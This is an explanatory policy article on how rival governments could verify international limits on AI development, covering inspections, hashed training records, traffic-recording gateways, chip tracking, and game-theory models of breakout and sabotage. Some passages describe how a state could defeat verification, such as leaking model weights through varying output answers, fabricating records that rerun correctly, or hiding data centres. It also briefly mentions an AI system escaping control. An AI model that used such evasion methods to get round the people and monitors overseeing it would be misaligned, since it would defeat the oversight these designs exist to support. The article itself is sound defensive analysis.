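
The risk of inspecting AI depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers several possible goals, from locating chips to testing models. The right-hand column below lists secrets that inspectors might learn along the way.

| What inspectors check | What they need | What else they might learn |
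|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a site has | Entry to the building and cameras that watch for removals | The site's weak points and the origin of its chips |
| Whether the chips carried out a large training run | Records of the chips' work, perhaps with a rerun of part of it | Training methods, data and military uses |
| Whether a model has dangerous abilities | Controlled access to the model | Its weights, or weaknesses in its defences |

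Model weights are probably the most valuable of these secrets. A stolen copy works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, whereas a spy who photographs part of a missile still has to build the missile. Inspectors who only count chips don't need access to the weights, but an intelligence service could use their visits to plant a device that gains access.

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights in one respect, because an expert can remember a good idea after seeing it. A method that halves the computing power needed for a model would help a country with few chips more than one with many. American companies would therefore worry about showing their methods to Chinese inspectors even if the weights were completely secure.

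Military AI work creates the same problem that Saddam's security office did in Iraq. The Pentagon's Maven system has run partly on Anthropic's Claude, so records of a commercial model's use could reveal how the armed forces choose targets. Governments could keep military work in separate buildings that inspectors can't enter, but they could also hide banned training runs there.

A visitor can also see where a data centre gets its power and cooling, and how well its owners guard it. A government that fears the kind of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* will not want its rival's experts walking around the site.

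China would have a further reason to refuse a count of its chips. American officials would learn how badly export controls had hurt Chinese developers and where to tighten them, so Beijing, like the British Admiralty, might find it more dangerous to reveal a shortage than a secret weapon. Inspectors might also find smuggled Nvidia chips, and American officials could use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers.

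### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. A warhead emits neutrons regardless of what its owner claims. Nobody knows of a comparable measurement that would show whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods aren't yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

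The value of extra nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would do the same. If there is none, a stolen training method could matter far more than the design of one more missile. Companies also own most of the secrets, so an American government that admitted foreign inspectors would risk the property of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

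In other ways the comparison overstates how hard AI is to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less risky at civilian sites in open societies, where there are fewer military secrets to find. Most large American data centres belong to private companies. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so they have less to lose from an inspection of those models.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that inspectors can more easily check a ban on making bomb material than a ban on turning it into bombs. The material comes from a few large plants, while the bombs could be built at many military bases. Chips and data centres are like the plants, and software is like bomb-building, so an agreement that limits computing power should need less intrusive inspection than one that limits algorithms.

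That advantage would shrink if developers learned to train a large model across many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 5,000-chip cluster that might take part in such a run, and inspectors might have to watch many clusters of that size. The paper's outlook is optimistic because governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. But rivals are reluctant to give that access, so engineers are looking for ways to check a data centre without seeing its secrets.

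Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with a technology if inspecting it would expose too much. Two governments could promise, for example, not to use AI agents against each other's power grids. The victim of an attack could notice it without inspecting anyone's data centre, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible. It would also learn of the violation only after the damage, so such a promise would do little against an AI system that could cause irreversible harm the first time it escaped control.

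## How is AI verification designed for parties that expect cheating?

Engineers who design verification for rivals assume that the party being verified may lie, that the verifier may spy, and that neither will trust hardware the other supplied. They need to determine whether known data centres did only the work their owners declared, and whether anyone has undeclared computing power. Researchers have fairly detailed methods for checking declared data centres, but have tested few of them. Finding undeclared data centres is harder, and a country that can hide a large one has little reason to cheat at a site that inspectors visit.

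### What the designers assume

Engineers working on computer security can usually trust somebody. A bank that rents cloud servers may fear hackers and other customers, but it trusts the company that designed the chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, either government could order its chip designers, factories, data centres and AI companies to deceive inspectors together. Several security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said they do not normally study this kind of threat. The working paper, which RAND released before formal peer review, draws on 18 such interviews.

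In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars evading checks and would have the chips in its own buildings. They want checks that make a violation far harder to carry out, for example by making a banned training run take over 100 times as long. A run that takes three months in the open would then take more than 25 years in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, also uses pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust.

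A device that monitors AI chips could also copy a model's weights or sabotage the chips, so the prover will want to take the device apart and see everything it sends out. But a prover that can handle the device freely may learn to fool it.

Nearly all the proposals involve monitoring computing power, because it is easier to count than software and developers need more and more of it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, the computing used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on universities, small companies and eventually people's own computers.

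### Four claims to check

A verifier who wants to be confident that no large violation took place has to check four claims, according to Baker and colleagues:

- The declared work really happened as the prover described it.
- That work followed the agreed rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- There are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A sensible cheater would violate whichever claim the verifier is least able to check. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The cheater would then hide a data centre and face a 30% chance of being caught, which better checks at declared sites wouldn't raise.

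### Recording the work and rerunning samples

Checking declared work starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a formula computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore commit to a record of its work without showing it to anyone. For a training run, the process could go like this:

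1. The data centre saves snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between them.
2. It computes a hash of each record and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator can't change a record later without the hash giving it away.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run at random, where a segment is the work between two snapshots.
4. The operator brings the records for those segments to a secure computing cluster. The cluster checks them against the hashes and repeats the work from one snapshot to the next.
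5. If the result is close enough to the operator's own snapshot, the segment passes. The verifier learns only whether it passed.

For a model that is already in use, the cluster would rerun a sample of users' requests and compare the answers.

The secrets are safe only if both sides trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides divide control of it. The verifier supplies the computers and guards them against tampering, while the prover controls the room around them, decides which wires leave it, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. This lets a lot of information in but very little out. A guard might still take a bribe, though the prover already runs that risk in its own data centres. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

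### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that 1% of the recorded segments are false. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. In general, if a share *p* of the segments is false, *k* checks find at least one with probability

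1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |

As long as there are many more segments than checks, the total number of segments hardly matters. This makes the method practical, since 300 checks work about as well for ten million segments as for a hundred thousand. But 1% of the work equals 1,000 chips running all the time in a data centre with 100,000 chips, and 10,000 in one with a million. The verifier would therefore need about ten times as many checks at the bigger site to catch a secret project of the same size.

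The formula also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If reruns exposed only half of the false segments checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%.

Honest operators can also fail checks, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next and a rerun may not match exactly. If one honest rerun in 1,000 failed for this reason, an honest operator facing 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of being wrongly accused, and an official who already expects cheating may not wait for a second test. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which this random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record.

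A more serious problem is a record that reruns correctly but doesn't describe what the data centre did. One proposed defence requires the prover to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order, which makes it difficult to prepare a convincing fake. Another has the verifier test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Experiments on these defences have been limited, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find an attack that defeats the defences.

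Once the verifier knows which model the prover trained, the secure cluster can also test the model against the agreed rules. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot used Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets only an approved program read encrypted data. Even a perfect test of this kind can't show whether the two governments chose a good rule, since a model trained below an agreed limit on computing power could still be dangerous.

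Sampling also can't find work that has no record. To detect it, the verifier has to compare the chip time the declared work needed with the chip time available. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6.5 million, the missing 700,000 could be idle time or about 1,000 chips doing undeclared work all month.

Power meters can help tell idle chips from busy ones. But a busy chip may do useful calculations at anything from under 1% to around 90% of its maximum rate, depending on the job, so the verifier can't work out how many calculations were done from electricity use alone. Baker and colleagues expect wide margins of error, which are acceptable only while small amounts of hidden computing do little harm.

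### A recorder at the data centre's door

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording whatever enters and leaves a data centre instead of measuring every chip. Their "Secure Gateway Device" sits on the connection between the AI chips and the outside world. They designed it mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests. It handles each outgoing answer as follows:

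1. It overwrites the technical fields around the message, where an operator could otherwise hide a signal.
2. It holds messages for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing gives away as little as possible.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends the hash to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original.

The verifier can later choose any hash and ask the prover to rerun a declared job in a secure cluster to show that it produced the hashed traffic.

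Each party brings its own components, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Each watches the other's components through optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that send part of the light in a fibre down a second path. The prover can see that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can see that the prover hasn't altered them.

The device needs random numbers for the fields it overwrites, and either side could hide a message in numbers it chose itself. So each side secretly picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

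Cankaya and colleagues also considered how a verifier could use the hashes to spy. It could hash many likely short phrases and look for a match. They estimate that one specialised machine could recover meaningful phrases of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month, and recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message.

Nobody has built the device. The team's only test was a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built equipment that rewrites traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges use fast network taps to record trades. But no one has shown that the parts work together or withstand a determined attack.

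The estimated costs are low. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the prover would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

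The biggest gap is in AI models' answers, which vary slightly from run to run. An operator could use that variation to smuggle out information. In the worst case, an operator who controlled every answer from 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, even if the verifier reran the answers. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in under three days. The gap would almost close if models always gave exactly the same answer under the same conditions. DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that comes close to this, apparently with little loss of speed.

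The device would make it hard to get large results out of the data centre, but it wouldn't stop secret work inside. A hidden job might still succeed if its useful result is a few lines of text. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other connection to the outside.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

None of these methods works on a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones.

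New chips are the easier of these two problems. Only a few companies make leading AI chips and the machines for printing them, and only three make the high-speed memory the chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, where location checks could help confirm that it stayed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

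Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million but leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden data centres with 100,000 chips each.

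Satellites can find large data centres more easily than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, though four is a tiny sample. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than researchers who use public images. But these figures are for data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

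Whether a hidden site of 10,000 chips could break an agreement depends on how much computation the agreement allows. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for three months, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 calculations. That would exceed the caps of 10^24 and 10^25 in two of the four proposals that set one. The other two set the cap at 10^27, which the same chips would take about eight years to reach. Satellites might be good enough for a loose agreement but nearly useless for a strict one. Scher et al., who propose the strictest cap, also want monitoring to begin at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, far fewer than a satellite could identify.

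The same limit also gets harder to enforce over time because better chips fit more computing power into a smaller building and developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. They think a search might work if the only sites that mattered were those with more than 50,000 chips.

Employees can reveal sites that cameras miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A secret project of similar size would have to keep hundreds of contributors quiet, as well as builders and technicians. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They warn that these programmes will detect less as AI systems take over more of the engineering.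 A government could also choose a small, loyal staff and watch them closely.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips added to or missing from a declared site | The site's layout and equipment | Feasible now, if inspectors can enter |
| Supply-chain records | New chips that never reach a registered site | Manufacturers' output and customers | A registry could take under a year; old chips are harder to trace |
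| Satellite images | Data centres of about 10 megawatts or more that nobody has hidden | Only what is visible from above | In use; poor for small or hidden sites |
| Power data | Large, steady electricity use, which may come from a factory or cryptocurrency mine | Customers' electricity records | Needs cooperation from power companies |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Whether a building contains AI chips | Anything else in the building | Feasible now, but inspectors need to know where to look |
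| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that employees know about | Other secrets, unless both sides limit the questions | Can start quickly; reliability unknown |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation, without the prover's consent | Secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement | In use; other countries can't easily check the findings |

The table omits rerunning samples and recording traffic because both depend on equipment that engineers haven't yet developed or properly tested. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away, and that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no work. One of the better-funded projects, on secure devices attached to AI chips, received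 $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

### What distrust does to the design

Designers who expect cheating don't want to rely on any single method. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use, combined with reruns
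- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers of verification may not fail independently. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and part of intelligence work all depend on people being willing to talk or unable to lie well, so a government with tight control over its scientists could weaken all three layers at once. If each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94%. If they tended to fail together, it would be lower. Six layers may therefore give less protection than six independent ones would, particularly in the first years of an agreement, when only these three would be ready.

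Distrust also determines which hardware a verification system can rely on. Security features inside AI chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but the chipmaker may answer to the rival government. These features have a poor security record even when the manufacturer isn't hostile. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

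For this reason, many proposals put the checks in separate devices, which can be simple and attach to existing chips. Both sides would agree on a public design, watch the devices being made, and scan or take apart a random sample. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, in which case manufacturers would have to produce and install millions of them. A government that accepted larger errors could use one sensor per rack of servers. The devices that collect the most information would also require changes to the hardware that connects the chips.

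Publishing a verification system's design lets each side check it for hidden functions, but also helps a cheater work out how to defeat it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for both sides to examine and keeping others secret. They are also wary of chips that run only with the verifier's approval, because the verifier could abuse the power to withhold it. They would require several parties to agree before anyone used that power.

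### When simpler checks are enough

Many of the expenses of AI verification come from assuming that a whole state is working to deceive the verifier. A national regulator that checks a company in its own country can usually trust the chipmaker, so it can read the chips' own activity counters instead of attaching sensors. It can also demand financial records and punish false statements. Allied governments could often rely on each other's regulators. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, would be more useful to these governments than to inspectors who suspected Nvidia or the customer.

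A narrower promise also needs fewer checks. If a company only wants to prove that it ran an agreed safety test on a certain model, the verifier can examine just that test and model. The verifier would have to search the country for hidden chips if the company had promised that it was training nothing else.

Some simple measures might work even between rivals. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment, but not the model or its code. The limit would have to tighten as new training methods send less data.

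Starting with simple checks could give false confidence. A government that trusted a weak inspection system might hold back while its rival cheated, leaving it less safe than if there were no agreement. That risk is a good reason not to base a strict limit on chip counts and interviews alone, but a weaker reason to delay counting chips, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold without a record.

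## How much monitoring or deterrence would hold an agreement between rivals?

No inspection system will catch every violation, so two governments that want an agreement have to decide how much monitoring is enough. That depends on how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive advantage. Arms control specialists call a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreement's limits a breakout. The response window is the time the other side has to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive. Inspectors who usually need a year to notice cheating are good enough if the window is two years, but not if it is six months.

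### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters call their proposal Plan A and present it as what should happen, not what will. As Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as they really would, which includes cheating when it pays. (Alexander, a blogger, wrote parts of the scenario.) The plan has four stages:

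1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence. Each declares its computing power, and new training runs stop while they negotiate the details.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
3. Training resumes under a limit on capabilities that both governments raise at the same pace. Companies share their algorithms but keep their model weights secret.
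4. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts. Researchers use those systems to work on alignment, and development restarts in 2040.

Alexander reports that the forecasters think Beijing might accept, because Chinese leaders have similar worries about AI and China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead.

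The forecasters don't propose a permanent halt, mainly because they doubt a treaty would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about three decades, and the last one expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason. The forecasters expect 98.5% of existing chips to be found and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team writes that colleagues had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

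A government could also quit openly and use its audited data centres to race. To prevent this, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers there before the other could seize them. The forecasters call this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

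In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such exposed data centres could invite seizure or a preemptive attack. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait during a crisis, but the owner of an exposed data centre may have to use it before a rival seizes or destroys it. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than countries with governments.

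Another critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the forecasters describe in detail how to make computing power visible but give the deal no real procedures for making decisions. This matters for monitoring because two governments could see the same unexplained power use and disagree about whether it was a bookkeeping error or a secret project.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

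In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter and longer halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

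Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the limit would already rule out training a similar model from scratch. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips in one place (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also bans some research on algorithms, because better algorithms could eventually make small training runs dangerous.

MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want almost every country to join the agreement, under an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Countries that refused could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt superintelligence projects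 if necessary.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

Both proposals assume that the United States and China distrust each other and would cheat if they could get away with it. They differ on how long a shared danger can keep rivals cooperating. The AI Futures Project expects the rivalry to break the treaty eventually, so it wants to use the time before then to build better AI under supervision. MIRI's researchers are more worried about the AI that would be built. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks people working on alignment with AI systems would probably reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. Soares would use Plan A mainly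 to gather evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

Mowshowitz also points out that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A. The same is true of the MIRI draft, which has even greater downsides.

### Why time works against a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developed a test that an agreement like Plan A would have to pass. It uses a model in which one country leads and a follower is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader's advances, which initially account for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

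A simplified version shows why. Suppose the follower's own research advances at a constant speed *a*, and that copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

When copying initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, this comes to twice the follower's original lag.

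Suppose both countries pause. Neither's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles more slowly, about once a year. A follower that cheats in month 24 starts from the same point as one that cheats on the first day, but its research is about four times as fast, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

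Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a breakout that the rival doesn't answer
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival breaks out

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, its rival restarts development and both get 1.0. When the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so it is better than cheating once *p* reaches about 32%. That is close to the one third needed in the earlier example of two countries that might cheat.

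The amount of monitoring needed depends on the length of the response window. If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month and the window is *w* months long, their chance of detecting it in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* can be as low as 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to detect a breakout. A shorter window requires a higher *m* and therefore costs more, since Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × *m*.

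| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, which is worth 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that date, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

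Even before month 18.9, an agreement is possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will race, whatever the inspectors do.

### What makes an agreement last longer

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan varies them one at a time for a pause that both countries plan to end after 36 months.

| Change | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
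| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never starts |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

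(After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.)

Shared safety research helps an agreement hold even though it doesn't slow down a country that cheats. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the payoffs raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less attractive and each country willing to pay more for monitoring, which shrinks the critical window to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the research still helps unless checking it raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

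Agreements between similar countries are harder to hold. A follower with as much computing power as the leader depends less on copying, so its progress doesn't slow as it catches up. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. When the rivals are exactly equal, a cheater moves ahead immediately, and whether an agreement can start depends on how long a lead the cheater needs. If six months is enough, no agreement can start.

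This seems to support Americans who want a bigger lead before negotiating, but a lead can also shorten an agreement by reducing what the follower gains from cooperating. When Gan assumes that the leader would end up with 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. This fits Salib's warning that Beijing won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Gan doesn't connect the two effects, so the model can't show whether export controls would make an agreement easier or harder on balance.

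### How much the numbers can bear

Gan's general point, that a visible gap can stay the same while the time to react shrinks, depends on only a few assumptions, but the month 18.9 result depends on many more. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The same group wrote Plan A, so the result isn't a fully independent check on that plan. The result comes from a single-author working paper, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, all of which he says he checked.

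The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's own simulation of that race, the chance is 80%. At that level, a government that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible at first. Safety research would make the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a scenario with much less danger, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once.

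Gan also assumes that a cheater can secretly run its whole national programme, whereas under Plan A a cheater could use only the chips that inspectors had not found. This difference is probably the main reason Gan's window is measured in months while the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to take more than a decade. If inspectors found fewer than 98.5% of the chips, the time would probably fall somewhere in between.

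The model leaves out the secrets that inspections would expose, which would make an agreement harder to hold. Suppose each country loses secrets worth 0.5 to inspections, whether or not it cheats. The most it would spend on monitoring then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the critical window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails before month 6. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, the agreement could never start. The model also assumes that every finding of cheating is true, but real inspectors would sometimes accuse an honest country, which might restart the race by mistake.

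A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but it leaves a 68% chance that a breakout succeeds, perhaps the most worrying point for a cautious government. That level of detection offers little reassurance if the rival is reckless or values winning more than anyone realised. Even if each country spent its entire gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start, a breakout would have about a 51% chance of going unnoticed until it was too late.

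### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Although Wang had earlier taken out an advertisement about winning the "AI War", the three argue that a state that openly sought AI dominance would provoke its rivals to stop it.

China would have a strong reason to wreck an American project that came close to superintelligence. It would expect to be dominated if the project succeeded, and to share in the disaster if the Americans lost control of it. The United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese project. If each government knows this, neither should attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes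 the leading powers' position.

A government would begin with spying. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage a training run, and later openly attack power or cooling systems. Bombing the data centre would be one of the last steps.

One objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but companies may use the same data centre to improve a chatbot and to work towards superintelligence. Amodei has described AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and no particular share is an obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that governments should state clearly in advance how they would escalate. That would help, but a rival, especially one with nuclear weapons, might still think a threat to bomb its territory was a bluff.

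Sabotage could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might not know a secret cyberattack had compromised its systems, and so might enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. They add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack, even if the fear was unjustified. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to try milder measures before violent ones, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Friedman's objection to the data centres in Canada and Mongolia applies here too, since the aim under MAIM is to destroy what gives the rival its advantage. A government that thought it could protect its own data centres might be tempted to attack first.

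The threat is also useless against a project that nobody can find. Researchers can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a developer can copy a finished model to another country before anyone attacks. The authors recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals, which would help show that no known site was being used for a dangerous project. But a country would then have to accept some of the inspection that a treaty would need, by a rival that has openly said it might use the information to choose targets.

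### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine why a country would want to break out of an agreement. They reject the view that building AGI before its competitors is in a powerful country's own interest. They think racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leave too little time for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They argue that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would give a country most of what it hopes to gain from racing, at much lower risk. Both later worked with Matthew Rendall on the article about the triple risk of an AI race, so the two works aren't independent.

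The result in Gan's model depends heavily on how much the rivals doubt that a successful breakout would bring domination. If a breakout were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the critical window would fall to 3.3 months and the agreement could last as long as the model applies. If it were worth 4, the critical window would be about 12.5 months and no agreement could start. So when officials tell each other that whoever wins AI wins everything, they raise the amount of monitoring they would need, whether or not they are right.

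Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious about deterrence than about cooperation. As Gan notes, they recognise that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. Sabotage that works today might fail against better-defended data centres or a project small enough to hide.

### What each side has to know

| Approach | What each side needs to know about the other | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
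| Plan A | Where nearly all its chips are, and what the audited ones are doing | The treaty collapses after both sides have built far more data centres, or a dangerous model passes the safety checks |
| MIRI's draft | Where even small groups of chips are, and what its researchers are working on | Better algorithms make small, hidden training runs dangerous, or governments stop fearing superintelligence |
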